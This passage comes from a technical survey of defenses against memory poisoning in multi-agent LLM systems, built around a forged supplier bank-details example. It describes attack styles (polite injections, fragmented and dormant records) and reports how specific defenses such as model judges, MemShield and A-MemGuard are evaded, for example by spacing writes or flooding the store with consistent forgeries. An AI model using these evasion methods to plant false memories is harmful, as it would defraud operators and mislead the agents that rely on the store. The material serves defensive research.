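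A novelty filter flags entries that look unlike the rest of the store. Gao and colleagues' filter weights the share of words new to the store at 0.55, new addresses and similar values at 0.25, and signs of an outside source at 0.20. It rejects any entry that scores above 0.68. Even with the last two terms at their maximum, about 42% of the words must be new for the filter to reject an entry. A forged notice about a known supplier, written in ordinary business language, would pass easily, while the filter might reject the first genuine entry about a new supplier.

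Some filters measure novelty by perplexity, which is how improbable the wording is according to a language model. These filters work poorly on memory stores because configuration values and web addresses have high perplexity, while well-written lies have low perplexity. In the benchmark, a plain perplexity filter reduced the share of ordinary tasks that agents answered correctly from 94.40% to 61.28% and stopped very little poisoning.

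### Classifiers and model judges

An injection classifier is a model trained to recognise text meant to give a language model orders. It needs only the text of the new entry, so it is easy to add to an existing store. But it can miss poisoned entries that contain no commands, like the one in the payment example.

Torres and colleagues wrote each of their 16 attacks in two styles, one commanding and one polite. In one example, the commanding version was an instruction to the assistant to copy an outside address on all client correspondence. The polite version was a note introducing the address's owner as a new colleague handling records, with a request to keep her in the loop. DataFilter, a model trained to detect injections, caught none of the attacks in either style. GPT-5.4-mini, prompted to look for injections, caught 85% of the commanding versions and 6% of the polite ones.

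Dash and colleagues argue that a check should therefore compare an entry with what the agent is allowed to store, do and contact, since a false network policy can read exactly like a real one. A model judge can attempt this. Gao and colleagues gave a small model, Qwen3-8B, the new entry, its source label and a shortened summary of the store, and asked it for a risk score, a decision and a brief reason. Unlike a word-overlap formula, a judge can weigh meaning, but it costs as much to run and is as exposed to manipulation as the judge in MemLineage.

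How much a judge helps depends heavily on the questions it has to answer. Torres and colleagues compared three policies on five memory systems with four models. Without protection, the agents saved harmful content in about 98% of attempts, and it later changed their behaviour in about 60%.

Under the loosest policy, the judge checks only whether the entry will be useful. This stopped few attacks, since a fraudster's notice looks very useful. The judge rejected about 3% of the polite attacks with GPT-5.4-mini, about 20% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and almost none with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

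The middle policy has the judge score four fields from 0 to 1, and ordinary code then applies two tests:

- usefulness = 0.6 × future utility + 0.4 × trust, which must exceed 0.4
- vulnerability = type × (1 − origin), which must stay below 0.6

An instruction scores 1.0 for type, contact information 0.1 and a fact 0. The user scores 1.0 for origin, a client 0.5 and an untrusted sender 0.2. If the judge classifies the false bank details from an untrusted sender as contact information, their vulnerability is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. If it also rates them as essential but gives them no trust, their usefulness is 0.6, and the policy saves them. An outright instruction from the same sender would score 0.8 on vulnerability and fail. The policy therefore mainly catches instructions. With GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini, it still let through at least 70% of the polite attacks on every memory system.

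The strictest policy uses seven questions, and the judge must first decide whether the content could change the agent's behaviour. If the entry scores badly on this, the policy rejects it. A second judge then looks for signs that the entry manipulated the first one. It receives the scores and the source's details instead of the entry's text, which should make it harder to manipulate in the same way. This policy let through an average of 15% of attacks with the three commercial models. With Llama 3.1 8B, a small, old model, it let through 77% because the model could not follow the format.

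The attackers in these tests did not know about the defense, and Torres and colleagues chose the weights by intuition, so the 15% figure is probably optimistic for a determined attacker. The comparison between the three policies seems more reliable because all of them faced the same attacks.

### Typed fields in place of free text

A store can also limit what an entry can contain. It can require information about a supplier to be entered as a record with a supplier identifier, an account number, a start date and a source, rather than as a sentence, which leaves no field for an instruction to pay without approval. Software then rejects any record that has an unknown identifier or has words where there should be a number.

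Typed fields alone don't catch false values, because a fraudster's account number is still a valid account number, but they make other checks more exact. The store can compare two account numbers directly instead of guessing from word overlap whether two sentences concern the same thing. It can also apply a rule to one field, such as requiring confirmation before an outside document can fill in an account number. Lin and colleagues' PerMIT system does something similar. It passes values from the agent's environment through a finite memory interface and requires confirmation of the exact value for use with a particular tool.

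Lessons and procedures are harder to fit into fields, but an operator could at least restrict stored procedures to approved tools and hide any free-text explanation from agents.

### What MemPoison tested

Gao and colleagues' benchmark has 1,227 cases. Each contains some clean background entries, one or more poisoned writes and a later task. The poison arrives from a user, a tool or another agent, and the cases fall into three levels:

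- In 353 cases, a single record is harmful by itself. An example is a false statement that a company's production system has moved to an address the attacker controls.
- In 253 cases, the attacker divides the harm among fragments. One entry mentions that there are two environments, another that the newer one is faster, and a third gives the newer one's address.
- In 621 cases, the record is dormant until its context arises. For example, it asks the agent to send a blind copy of the month-end financial report to an outside address.

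Gao and colleagues ran every case on ten models with three kinds of store. One keeps each entry as a block of text, another splits it into single facts, and the third keeps the original along with summaries. For each task the model received the three best-matching entries. The corruption rate is the share of tasks in which the model gave the answer the attacker wanted.

| Defense | All cases | One harmful record | Fragments | Dormant record |
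|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.55% | 45.37% | 51.73% | 76.72% |
| Perplexity filter | 58.64% | 50.49% | 45.18% | 68.75% |
| Source-reliability retrieval | 52.42% | 43.70% | 17.04% | 71.79% |
| Novelty filter | 43.39% | 41.07% | 20.41% | 54.07% |
| Injection classifier | 27.65% | 12.57% | 30.38% | 35.11% |
| Consistency check | 20.09% | 4.77% | 22.54% | 27.80% |
| Model judge | 17.84% | 12.11% | 22.42% | 19.23% |
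| Combined | 10.70% | 3.94% | 11.64% | 14.16% |

Source-reliability retrieval is the only method here that acts purely at retrieval. It multiplies each entry's relevance by a weight for its source, from 1.0 for the clean background down to 0.3 for messages from other agents. The combined defense uses this weighting, the consistency check and the novelty filter, but not the model judge.

Without a defense, the rate ranged from 54.67% for GPT-4o to 66.87% for GPT-5, so the more capable of these two models was also easier to corrupt. Both are now old, but these results give no reason to think that a better model would solve the problem by itself. The store that splits entries into facts had the lowest rate, at 56.58%, compared with 63.14% for the store with summaries and 67.91% for the one with blocks of text. Splitting an entry can separate the harmful part from the words that would have retrieved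 it. The facts were still free text, so this isn't a test of typed fields.

The benchmark stores are small, which favours the attacker. When Gao and colleagues moved the cases to two real memory products, Mem0 and MemGPT, and added 500 ordinary records, the corruption rate without defences was 39% to 44%. It fell to about 21% on Mem0 when the search matched records by meaning alone rather than by both meaning and wording. A fixed formula scored the answers by comparing their wording with that of the expected answers. It agreed with human reviewers on 98% of clearly clean or clearly poisoned answers, but it counted as poisoned some answers that the reviewers found ambiguous, so the rates may be slightly high.

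### Why fragments and dormant records get through

The consistency check nearly eliminated corruption by single harmful records but did not stop about a fifth of the fragment cases and more than a quarter of the dormant ones. It examines one new entry at a time and can compare it with earlier ones, but it only looks for contradictions. One fragment might record that a company has two environments, and another that one of them is faster. Both claims are unremarkable, and neither contradicts the other or anything else in the store. No entry contains the harmful conclusion, which the model draws later when it reads the fragments together.

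Dormant records get through for a different reason. A rule about month-end reports contradicts nothing if the store has no other rule about them. A tester who tried the rule on the agent's tasks the day it was saved would also find nothing wrong, because the rule doesn't affect those tasks.

Gao and colleagues describe both as structural blind spots of write-time checks, but their figures support this better for fragments than for dormant records. The undefended rates differ between levels, so it is fairer to compare the share of corruption each defense removed. The model judge removed 73% for single records, 75% for dormant records and only 57% for fragments. This makes sense, because a request to send financial reports to an outside address is suspicious whenever one reads it. A judge that considers what the entry would do, as well as whether it contradicts something, can often catch such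 a request at writing, but it cannot tell from a harmless fragment which fragments will follow.

Source-reliability retrieval was the best single method against fragment attacks, cutting corruption from 51.73% to 17.04%, but it barely helped against other attacks. A fragment attack usually needs several fragments among the three entries the model receives, so ranking one of them lower can be enough to stop the attack. A single harmful record often stays in the top three despite its lower weight, especially if nothing else in the store answers the query.

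An audit of the write-time defenses supports the same conclusion. In 38.59% of fragment cases, the store accepted the fragments but the search did not retrieve them all together. When the search did retrieve them all, they influenced the answer 83.6% of the time. Some of the apparent protection against fragments therefore comes from incomplete retrieval and would shrink in a system that shows the model more entries. Dormant records passed every stage and influenced the answer in 47.16% of cases, compared with 25.79% for single records.

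These results don't justify moving checks from writing to retrieval. Every write-time check in the table except the perplexity filter reduced overall corruption by more than source-reliability retrieval did, and the consistency check and the judge left less than half as much corruption as that method. But the table includes only one simple retrieval method, which never examines the content of entries. The combined result of 10.70% suggests that the two kinds of check catch partly different attacks. That result held when Gao and colleagues gave each family of similar cases equal weight, which lowered the rate to 9.08%.

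### False alarms and lost memories

Nearly everything that agents write is harmless, so even a good filter raises mostly false alarms. Suppose a company's agents write 10,000 entries a day, 10 of them poisoned, and the filter catches 80% of the poisoned entries and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones. Each day it flags 8 poisoned entries and about 100 clean ones, and misses 2 poisoned entries. If an employee needs five minutes per alert, reviewing a day's alerts takes about nine hours.

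The result depends mostly on the false-alarm rate. The table keeps the other invented numbers fixed.

| Clean entries flagged | False alarms a day | Total alerts | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 40 | 48 | 17% |
| 1% | 100 | 108 | 7% |
| 15% | 1,499 | 1,507 | 0.5% |

The rates in the top and bottom rows come from real tests. Bhowmik (2026), in *The Price of Safety*, ran defenses on long conversations that contained no attacks. A model judge that looked for suspicious messages blocked 9 of 2,250 messages (0.4%), the same three in each of three runs. Adding the judge raised token use by 1.5%. The measured accuracy of the agent's answers rose by 4.7 points, but Bhowmik does not count this as a benefit, because blocking a message also changes the memories the agent extracts afterwards. The conversations were everyday chat between two people. A store full of changing account numbers,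 addresses and permissions would contain much more that such a judge could find suspicious.

The 15% comes from MemPoison, where Gao and colleagues set the adjustable thresholds so that the filters would keep about 85% of clean memories in a calibration sample. Their corruption rates were therefore measured with filters that could reject up to roughly one clean entry in seven. An operator who can't accept that many rejections would have to relax the thresholds and should expect more corruption than the table of defenses shows.

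This drawback barely appears in their accuracy figures. Agents answered 94.40% of ordinary tasks correctly without a defense and 93.77% with the combined one. These tasks involved no later updates, and the consistency and novelty filters let the clean background straight into the store, so the filters had no chance to reject a genuine correction. Gao and colleagues show the risk with an extreme filter that rejects every new entry. It reduced corruption to 3.70%, but accuracy was 2.20% on tasks that depended on a genuine update.

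Torres and colleagues tested more directly whether such protections make agents less useful. They gave their agents a simulated working week of 32 emails and calendar events, some of which changed earlier deadlines or meetings, and then asked about the contents. They scored the answers by their overlap with reference answers, using F1, which ranges from 0 to 1. For A-Mem, the memory system they report on in most detail, the strictest policy or an added check at retrieval lowered the score by 0.01 to 0.04 on the models that lost accuracy. The agents still chose the right tool about as often as before. With both protections, attacks changed the agent's behaviour in fewer than 12% of cases on average with each commercial model, and in 20% with Llama.

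That is a good trade if it holds up outside the test. The scores measure whether the agent could still answer questions about the week, not how many useful entries the policy rejected. Performance also dropped more in some combinations. Llama blocked legitimate and harmful entries alike, and ExpeL, which stores records of successful actions, tended to get worse as the policy became stricter. The published sample events include only two changes, a rescheduled demonstration and a new meeting room, and both come from colleagues, whom the policy trusts. A real notice from a supplier about a new bank account would be harder to handle, and would probably score badly on several of the seven questions.

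A badly tuned filter can reduce performance much more. Bhowmik cites a result from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, in which a detector's false alarms cut the share of ordinary tasks that GPT-4o completed from 69.0% to 41.5%. Lin and colleagues recommend separately reporting how many legitimate writes a store accepts, which would make these losses visible.

### Holding entries until something confirms them

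Most alerts are false, so rejecting every flagged entry would discard about 100 useful entries a day in the invented example. A store can instead hold flagged entries where agents cannot read them, and move them to shared memory once something confirms them.

*MemSentry* (2026) uses fixed rules to decide which entries to store. Anything from an unverified external source is quarantined, regardless of its content. The system accepts a write only if the source is trusted, the writer has permission to change that part of the memory, the risk is low and the content belongs to a harmless category such as schedules or preferences. These rules would stop agent A's false bank details without having to judge whether they look false. They would also hold nearly everything else A writes, since A's job is to read outside documents. The approach therefore works only if a person or another process deals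 with the quarantined entries.

The write check in *MAPLE-Guard* can reject an entry, quarantine it, accept it, or accept it with a notice that the content is unverified. The notice leaves the original text in place, so a harmful instruction remains readable and the protection depends on the model following the warning. A separate check, with a lower risk limit, applies when an entry moves from an agent's private memory to the shared store. An entry with a risk of 0.40 can stay in private memory but cannot be shared. This distinction is sensible because a doubtful note is often much less risky when one agent uses it in its own work than when every agent can read it.

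Ding and colleagues describe designs that separate evidence from belief. The store keeps an unalterable copy of the source and derives a fact from it only after checking that the source supports the fact. In the payment example, the supplier document would go into the evidence store immediately, but agent C could not use the account number as a fact until it passed validation. Checking the number against the document alone would not be enough, because the document contains the false number.

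Confirmation must therefore come from another source, and counting the entries that agree is a poor way to find one. Suppose, for illustration, that one document in ten gives a wrong account number. If errors in two documents are independent, both are wrong only one time in a hundred, and they would rarely give the same wrong number. But if A's entry, B's summary and a quarterly digest all derive from one document, all three are wrong one time in ten. The two extra entries add no evidence, and they would still agree with the first if the document were forged.

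The parent links described in the previous section let the store count separate origins instead of separate entries, but they cannot reveal that the same fraudster sent three emails from three addresses. Louck's requirement of independent trusted parties covers that case, because untrusted documents don't count, however many there are. Trusting an entry because a task appeared to succeed is not a safe substitute. MAPLE-Guard raises an entry's trust after a task succeeds, but in its tests the benchmark's answer key determined success. A company has no answer key, and a transfer to a fraudster's account would look successful because it goes through without an error.

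A person can also confirm entries. Lin and colleagues cite VerificAgent, in which people audit candidate memories before the system freezes them for use. At 108 alerts a day, this takes a lot of reviewers' time, so it makes sense to reserve it for entries that could lead an agent to move money or change permissions, and to let the rest expire if nothing confirms them.

Holding an entry also delays genuine changes, because agents keep using the old value in the meantime. The supplier still gets paid correctly if the notice was forged, but if it was genuine, agent C may send the money to a closed account. For a field like this, the store could mark the existing value as disputed while a change is pending, so that C postpones the payment until someone has phoned the supplier.

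## Checking entries when they are retrieved and when they are acted on

If a store accepts the forged supplier document in March, the company has two more chances to catch it. Software can check the entry when agent C retrieves it for an invoice (a read-time check). It can also check C's proposed transfer together with the entries it is based on (an action gate).

Later checks have more information. Unlike a write-time check, a read-time check has the query and the other entries retrieved for it, so it can examine together fragments that looked harmless separately. It can also use facts discovered after an entry was written, for example that the sender of a document accepted in March was found in May to be a fraudster. An action gate can use all of this and also consider the possible damage, which is usually smaller for a wrong answer about a supplier than for a wrong transfer.

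### What the later checks cost

The disadvantage of checking entries at retrieval is that the same entry may be checked many times. Suppose a company's agents write 10,000 entries a day and make 50,000 queries, each of which returns five entries. Checking each entry once, when it is written, takes 10,000 checks a day, while checking every retrieved entry takes 250,000, or 25 times as many. If only 2% of queries lead to a risky action, such as a payment, checking only the entries used for those 1,000 actions takes 5,000 checks.

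The factor of 25 matters more for slow checks than for fast ones. *MEMSAD* (2026) describes an anomaly detector for new entries and reports that it takes about 2 milliseconds per write. A check that fast would need 20 seconds of computing a day if run when entries are written and about eight minutes if run when they are retrieved. A model judge that takes half a second per entry would need 83 minutes a day at writing, 35 hours at retrieval, or 42 minutes if run before risky actions. A store can therefore run simple rules at every retrieval but has to limit model calls.

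Checking memories every time they are retrieved also creates more chances to drop harmless ones. Bhowmik ran a read-time filter on the same attack-free conversations as the write-time judge described earlier, using the same model for both. The filter dropped 2.2% of the memories it judged, whereas the write-time judge had blocked 0.4% of messages. Because the filter judged the ten memories retrieved for each question, 14.9% of questions lost at least one. A blind audit of 50 dropped memories found good reason to drop only two.

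Of the 50 audited memories, 26 were relevant to the question, but losing them turned a correct answer into a wrong one in only three cases, and overall accuracy did not measurably change. An agent about to make a payment might be less able to do without relevant memories than one answering questions about a conversation.

Bhowmik's filter added work at retrieval without the benefit of checking then, because it received each memory alone, without the question, the other memories or the message the memory came from. It also repeated its mistakes, dropping each distrusted memory 2.4 times on average. If a verdict doesn't depend on the query, the filter might as well run once, when the memory is written, and the verdict can be saved with the entry. Bhowmik suggests giving the filter the question and the original message but did not test this.

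### Permission and trust in MAP-Graph

*MAP-Graph* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory layer that checks entries when they are retrieved and again before an agent acts on them. Like the lineage records described earlier, the layer's graph records the sources, agents and earlier entries behind each entry, so it can detect a summary that hides an untrusted source.

At retrieval, MAP-Graph first removes every entry that the requesting agent may not read. A derived entry gets the intersection of its parents' permissions. If managers and HR may read one parent, and managers and payment agents may read the other, only managers may read the summary. MAP-Graph then ranks the remaining entries by

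score = relevance × path trust

and returns the top five. Relevance measures how close the entry is to the query in meaning. Path trust runs from 0 to 1 and depends on the entry's history.

Permission has to be a filter because a multiplier only changes the order of the results. If a store holds only three entries about a supplier and one is confidential, a search that returns the top five will include the confidential one however low it ranks. It would include a poisoned entry for the same reason, so ranking alone is weak protection when the store has few entries on a subject.

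Path trust is the product of six factors. The table shows the calculation for two versions of agent B's summary, one drawn from the company's supplier register and one from the forged document. The example assumes source trust of 0.90 for the register and 0.30 for the forged document, and one high-trust ancestor for the clean summary. The other values follow from the paper's constants.

| Factor | How MAP-Graph sets it | Summary of the register | Summary of the forged document |
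|---|---|---|---|
| Source trust | Lowest trust among the original sources | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Path integrity | 1, multiplied by 0.25 if any ancestor is untrusted or poisoned | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Transformation | 1, minus 0.10 for a summary and 0.03 for each step from the original record | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Permission | 1 if the agent may read the entry, otherwise 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Verification | 1, plus 0.05 for each high-trust ancestor, up to 1.20 | 1.05 | 1.00 |
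| Writer reliability | 0.95 by default | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Path trust** | **Product of the six** | **0.78** | **0.06** |

Even if the forged version matches the query better, with a relevance of 0.95 against 0.70, the clean summary still ranks far ahead, with a score of 0.55 against 0.06. Private and revoked ancestors carry separate penalties of 0.45 and 0.15, and the penalties multiply.

No combination of other factors can offset the penalty for an untrusted ancestor. Even with perfect source trust, no summarising and the full verification bonus, an entry from a reliable writer would reach only 0.25 × 1.20 × 0.95 = 0.285. But the penalty applies only if someone has marked the source as untrusted. If the platform had recorded the forged document as an ordinary internal file, the right-hand column could look just like the one beside it.

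### MAP-Graph's action gate

When an agent proposes an action, the gate examines the entries that support it. It requires a path trust of 0.30 for an answer, 0.60 for other actions of low or medium risk, and 0.85 for high-risk ones. It applies four rules in order:

1. It blocks a high-risk action if any supporting entry has an untrusted, private or revoked ancestor.
2. If no supporting entry survives the earlier checks, it asks for new verification of a medium-risk action and refers a high-risk one to the user.
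3. If a supporting entry has a private, revoked or untrusted history, or the agent had no right to read it, the gate blocks the action, redacts it or asks for verification, depending on the risk and the cause.
4. If even the most trusted supporting entry falls short of the threshold, the gate redacts, asks for verification or asks the user. Otherwise it allows the action.

The first rule stops a transfer based on the forged document. The clean summary has a path trust of 0.78, which is enough for answering a question or drafting a reminder, but C would have to ask the user before making a payment based on it. If C retrieved the register's own record instead, there would be no deduction for summarising, so path trust would be 0.90 and the payment could go ahead. This seems right, since an agent that sends money should read the account number from the register.

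The fourth rule has a gap because it applies the threshold only to the most trusted supporting entry. A highly trusted record of the supplier's address could satisfy the threshold for a payment even if the account number came from a much less trusted entry. Checking the entry that supplied each important value, as Xu and colleagues do for individual claims, would close this gap.

If an employee asks C for the supplier's account number and then makes the transfer by hand, the company has made a high-risk payment on evidence that only had to meet the low 0.30 threshold for answers. An operator should probably classify an answer containing payment details as a high-risk action.

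### How MAP-Graph performed

Wang, Yan and colleagues tested MAP-Graph on 2,700 synthetic tasks in corporate workflow, software engineering and research assistance. In each task, four agents worked in a fixed order and proposed an action, which the software simulated. The tasks were split into six groups of 450. One group contained poisoned memories, two contained private information or withdrawn permissions, one varied the risk of the action, and two contained nothing harmful. A task counted as a success if the system allowed a permissible action or stopped an impermissible one, even if it used the wrong method to stop it.

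MAP-Graph was compared with seven other arrangements and also tested with its parts removed one at a time. The table includes three of the other arrangements: a shared store without protection, an adaptation of MemLineage that checks ancestry only before high-risk actions, and "flat labels", which puts the same kinds of labels on each entry as MAP-Graph but does not trace the entry's ancestors.

| System | Task success | Unsafe actions, all tasks | Attack success, poisoned tasks | Unauthorised reads that succeeded |
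|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP-Graph | 94.96% | 1.52% | 0% | 0% |
| Without the gate | 69.44% | 27.00% | 34.89% | 0% |
| Without path trust | 87.37% | 8.56% | 0% | 0% |
| Without the permission filter | 96.00% | 0.04% | 0.22% | 100% |
| Adapted MemLineage | 74.37% | 21.19% | 22.22% | 100% |
| Flat labels | 74.67% | 20.81% | 36.44% | 43.08% |
| Shared store, no protection | 67.30% | 28.37% | 30.89% | 100% |

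Without the gate, attack success rose from 0 to 34.89%, slightly worse than in the unprotected store. So filtering by permission and ranking by trust on their own gave no visible protection against poisoned memories. The flat-label system had a check before actions, but attacks still succeeded 36.44% of the time, which suggests that a gate is of little use against summaries whose sources it can't trace.

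These attack rates include every approval of an action that the system should have stopped, whether or not a poisoned entry caused it. Even a setup with no stored memory scored 33.56%. The rates therefore show that the gate stopped bad actions that the model, Qwen2.5-7B, would have approved, but not how often a poisoned entry changed the model's decision.

Removing the permission filter raised task success from 94.96% to 96.00%, but it also let every observed attempt at an unauthorised read succeed. The gate still stopped nearly all the harmful actions, though only after an agent had read information it wasn't permitted to see. A company that measured only completed tasks and harmful actions would conclude that the filter made its system worse.

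MAP-Graph's remaining failures were all in the group that varied the risk of the action, where it wrongly approved 41 of 450 (9.11%). Wang, Yan and colleagues attribute this to the gate's thresholds. The filter may also have contributed, because unsafe approvals almost disappeared when they removed it. It may have hidden entries from the agent whose history would have made the gate refuse. If so, the gate should be able to examine the labels of restricted entries without showing their contents to the agent, though they did not test this.

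The thresholds also stopped some legitimate work. MAP-Graph intervened unnecessarily in 95 (about 10%) of the 960 tasks where the action was permissible. The unprotected store did no better on harmless tasks, so the model's own caution seems to account for much of this.

The benchmark made the job easier than it would be in practice. It supplied correct labels for trust, privacy, revocation and risk, and MAP-Graph only had to follow them. The software also emptied the memory between tasks, so the results give little evidence about entries that cause harm weeks later. Each task ran only once. The adapted version of MemLineage lacked the original's signatures and log.

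The size of the improvement also depends on the model. On a subset of 540 tasks with Qwen, unsafe actions fell from 22.59% under flat labels to 2.04% under MAP-Graph. With GLM-4-9B, another small model, they fell from 1.30% to 0.19%, and overall task success was slightly lower than under flat labels. None of these models is close to the current frontier, so the tests are better evidence for how the checks rank than for any particular percentage.

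### Signs of coordination among retrieved entries

MAP-Graph scores each retrieved entry by its own history. Deshmukh, Das and Kiran (2026), in *MemShield*, look for signs that somebody planted several of the entries together. MemShield's first stage ignores the text and computes three numbers from the batch of entries that a query returns:

- the share of pairs written within a short time of each other
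- writer overlap, which is 1 minus the number of different writers divided by the number of entries
- the largest share of entries with the same context tag, such as a session name

In the MemShield example, an agent asks whether a vegan could eat a Reuben sandwich, which contains beef. The search returns four entries. An attacker wrote three of them within four seconds in one session, answering yes each time, and the fourth is an older encyclopedia entry. Three of the six pairs are close in time, so the timing score is 0.50. The four entries have two writers, so writer overlap is also 0.50. Three of the four entries share a session, so session overlap is 0.75. A weighted formula combines these into a score of 0.91, and MemShield flags the batch because the score is above the 0.78 threshold.

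If the first stage doesn't flag a batch, a model judges each entry separately, and MemShield flags the batch if the most suspicious entry scores above a second threshold. Over 48 combinations of model, search method and dataset, the judge by itself caught an average of 38% of the poisoned batches, and none with one of the four models. The three numbers caught 99% both with and without the judge.

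MemShield also made 67.8% fewer model calls than a system that judges every entry, largely because two thirds of the test batches were poisoned. The first stage flags those without calling a model, while nearly every clean batch still goes to the judge. In a store where almost all traffic is clean, the reduction would be closer to 5%, roughly the share of clean batches that the first stage flags by mistake. An operator would do better to run the first stage alone and use the judge only for risky actions.

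False alarms are a bigger problem. Deshmukh and Das say the results fall within a statistical bound of about 8.2%, but that bound covers only the judge, and the measured rate for the whole system was 9.6%. At 50,000 queries a day, the system would wrongly flag 4,800 batches, compared with 96 if the check ran only before the 1,000 risky actions.

The rate could be even higher in a shared store, because honest agents also write in bursts. If agent A reads a contract and saves three facts from it within a few seconds, a later search that returns those facts and one older entry produces the same three numbers as the sandwich attack. It therefore makes more sense to check entries that look coordinated more closely before a payment than to discard them.

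An attacker who knows about MemShield can also spread the writes out. Changing writers reduced the share of attacks caught to 73%, spacing out the times reduced it to 87%, and disguising all three signals reduced it to 47%. MemShield isn't designed to catch a single poisoned entry, so it would miss B's summary of the forged document. Even a batch of A's entry, B's summary and the quarterly digest would look unremarkable, because each has a different writer and date.

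### Comparing what each entry leads to

*A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the reasoning that retrieved entries produce. A model explains how each entry relates to the query, and A-MemGuard reduces each explanation to a chain of entities and relations. It then discards the entries whose chains differ too much from the others.

Suppose C retrieves B's summary along with records of two earlier payments. Reasoning from the records leads to the supplier's real account, but reasoning from the summary leads to a different one, so A-MemGuard drops the summary. It also saves the rejected reasoning as a "lesson". Before C acts, A-MemGuard compares its plan with similar lessons and makes C revise the plan if it finds a match. This is meant to stop an error from becoming a precedent for the next task.

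Wei and colleagues report that A-MemGuard cut attack success by more than 95%, and by more than 60% for attacks that build on the agent's own earlier mistakes. The method depends heavily on their assumption that only a small part of the memory is malicious. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026), which proposes a competing defense, reports that A-MemGuard fails when an attacker floods the store with consistent forgeries, because these become the consensus.

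In a shared store, this can happen without a flood of entries. If C retrieves A's entry, B's summary, the digest and one genuine payment record, three of the four lead to the fraudster's account. A-MemGuard would then discard the genuine record and might save the correct reasoning as a mistake to avoid. Lineage records make it possible to count the three derived entries as one origin, which would prevent this. Like the consistency check, A-MemGuard would still tend to reject the first notice of a genuine change of bank.

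When there is only one entry, there is nothing to compare it with. *MemForm* (2026), which adapts A-MemGuard for its own benchmark, skips the comparison in that case and does not count the entry as safe. An action gate should also distinguish unchecked entries from safe ones, because an unchecked entry is a reason to ask someone before making a payment. Fragment attacks probably also get past A-MemGuard, because it derives a separate reasoning chain from each entry.

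Each chain takes at least one model call, or 250,000 calls a day in the earlier example. Restricting the comparison to risky actions would cut this to 5,000. Lin and colleagues find that researchers have focused their defenses on the retrieval stage, but methods that need this many calls make more sense at the action gate.

### When retrieval leaves no record

All of these checks require knowing which entries the agent received. A security team might look in the log of tool calls, since many agents search memory by calling a tool. Leong (2026), in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, tested how much such a log can reveal. The attack in the study plants a rule in memory that later makes the agent email information to an outside address.

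When the agent can get that address only through a logged memory call, the call has to come before the email. Leong found no exception in 289 successful attacks, though the result is nearly true by definition. A detector that flagged any session in which a memory call preceded an email caught 1,879 of 1,919 successful attacks and flagged only 40 of 601 sessions in which the attack failed.

The detector flagged between 24.7% and 57.6% of harmless sessions in Leong's test of 13 models, because agents also look things up before writing to people when no attacker is involved. If 1% of sessions are attacks, fewer than four alerts in 100 would be real even at the lower rate. Adding a check for outside recipients did not solve the problem. That check alone flagged all 129 legitimate emails to other businesses, and requiring both signs still flagged 45%. Leong recommended the pattern as a first filter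 in an earlier version of the paper but has withdrawn the recommendation.

The log can also omit the retrieval entirely. In many systems, the surrounding software searches the store and puts the results into the prompt before the model starts, so the agent never calls a tool to retrieve them. In one comparison using GPT-4.1, the detector flagged all 39 attacks when the agent made the memory call, but none of the 57 when the software fetched the entry. The attacks still worked in the second case, but the detector had no call to observe.

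The two agents that Dash and colleagues compared differ in this respect. OpenClaw's memory searches appear in the log, but a poisoned entry that Hermes loads automatically can influence a payment without the log showing that Hermes read it.

Leong's remedy is for the software to log its own retrievals. OpenTelemetry, a common standard for recording what software does, already has a separate type of record for retrievals. But a record that an entry was retrieved would not prove that it influenced the action. In some of the attacks in Leong's data, the agent looked up a harmless fact and then used an address that the software had put in the agent's prompt. For a high-risk action, the safest assumption is that every entry in the prompt influenced it, including those loaded at the start of the session.

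An incomplete record could defeat even MAP-Graph's gate. If the record lists no supporting entries for a payment, the gate's second rule refers the payment to the user. But if the record lists one trusted entry and omits a poisoned entry that the software loaded silently, the gate could approve the payment.

### Dividing the checks

It is reasonable to run each test as soon as the information it needs is available, but to postpone tests that take a lot of compute or a person's time until a risky action depends on the entry. Looking for commands or contradictions requires only the entry and the store, so it should happen when the entry is written. Permissions and trust labels can change later, so they should be checked at every retrieval, which takes little compute. Model calls that compare several entries, and confirmation by a person, should mostly wait until the action gate.

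The best time to check an entry depends partly on its type. Agents write few procedures and may follow each one hundreds of times, so reviewing a procedure carefully when it is written takes little effort per use. Notes about suppliers are numerous, and many will never support a payment, so having an employee confirm them all on arrival would waste time.

| Kind of entry | At writing | At every retrieval | Before a high-risk action |
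|---|---|---|---|
| Single values, such as account numbers | Compare with the trusted value | Permission and trust label | Confirm the exact value with an independent trusted source |
| Free-text facts and summaries | Record all parents and run a model judge | Permission, trust label and number of separate origins | Judge all the supporting entries together with the action |
| Records of past tasks | Check that no required step is missing | The same, plus signs of coordinated writing | Check the new plan for the required steps |
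| Procedures | Review by a person | Permission and approved version | Put each risky step through the gate separately |

For a low-risk action, the first two columns are usually enough. High-risk actions include those that move money, change permissions, send confidential information outside the company or are hard to reverse. The operator should list these actions in advance, because an agent that has read a poisoned entry may describe a payment to a fraudster as routine.

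The gate should refer an action to a person only when it cannot settle the matter itself. If an employee needed five minutes to confirm each of the 1,000 risky actions a day, the work would take 83 hours. If the gate could clear 97% of them from trusted records, the remaining 30 would take two and a half hours. The phone call about the supplier's new account number happens when the first invoice is due, and the recorded confirmation can cover later payments to the same account.

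## Enforcing the rules in the storage service

The checks described so far work only if agents cannot skip them, so software outside the model has to enforce them. If an operator instead wrote a rule into agent A's instructions, such as "never mark an outside account number as trusted", A would apply it with the same model that reads the forged supplier document. If A concluded from the document that the number came from the company's own finance department, it would mark the number as trusted while appearing to follow the rule. Ordinary code avoids this problem because nothing written in a document changes how it compares two values.

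Some vendors now give similar advice. *Memory security best practices*, part of the documentation for the memory product Zep, tells developers to treat all retrieved content as untrusted and warns that putting delimiters and labels around it does not remove the risk. It advises them to accept a memory as evidence for a decision but never as permission to act. *Inside the lethal trifecta*, from the security company Sophos, recommends assuming that an attacker will at some point control the model, and relying on safeguards outside it, such as separate processes, isolated credentials and human approval.

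### The reference monitor

Designers of operating systems met this problem decades ago, because they could not rely on a program to police its own access to files. James Anderson's 1972 study for the US Air Force described a solution, a component called a reference monitor, which has three properties:

- It checks every access, and there is no other way to reach the data.
- The programs it governs cannot alter it.
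- It is small enough for people to analyse and test thoroughly.

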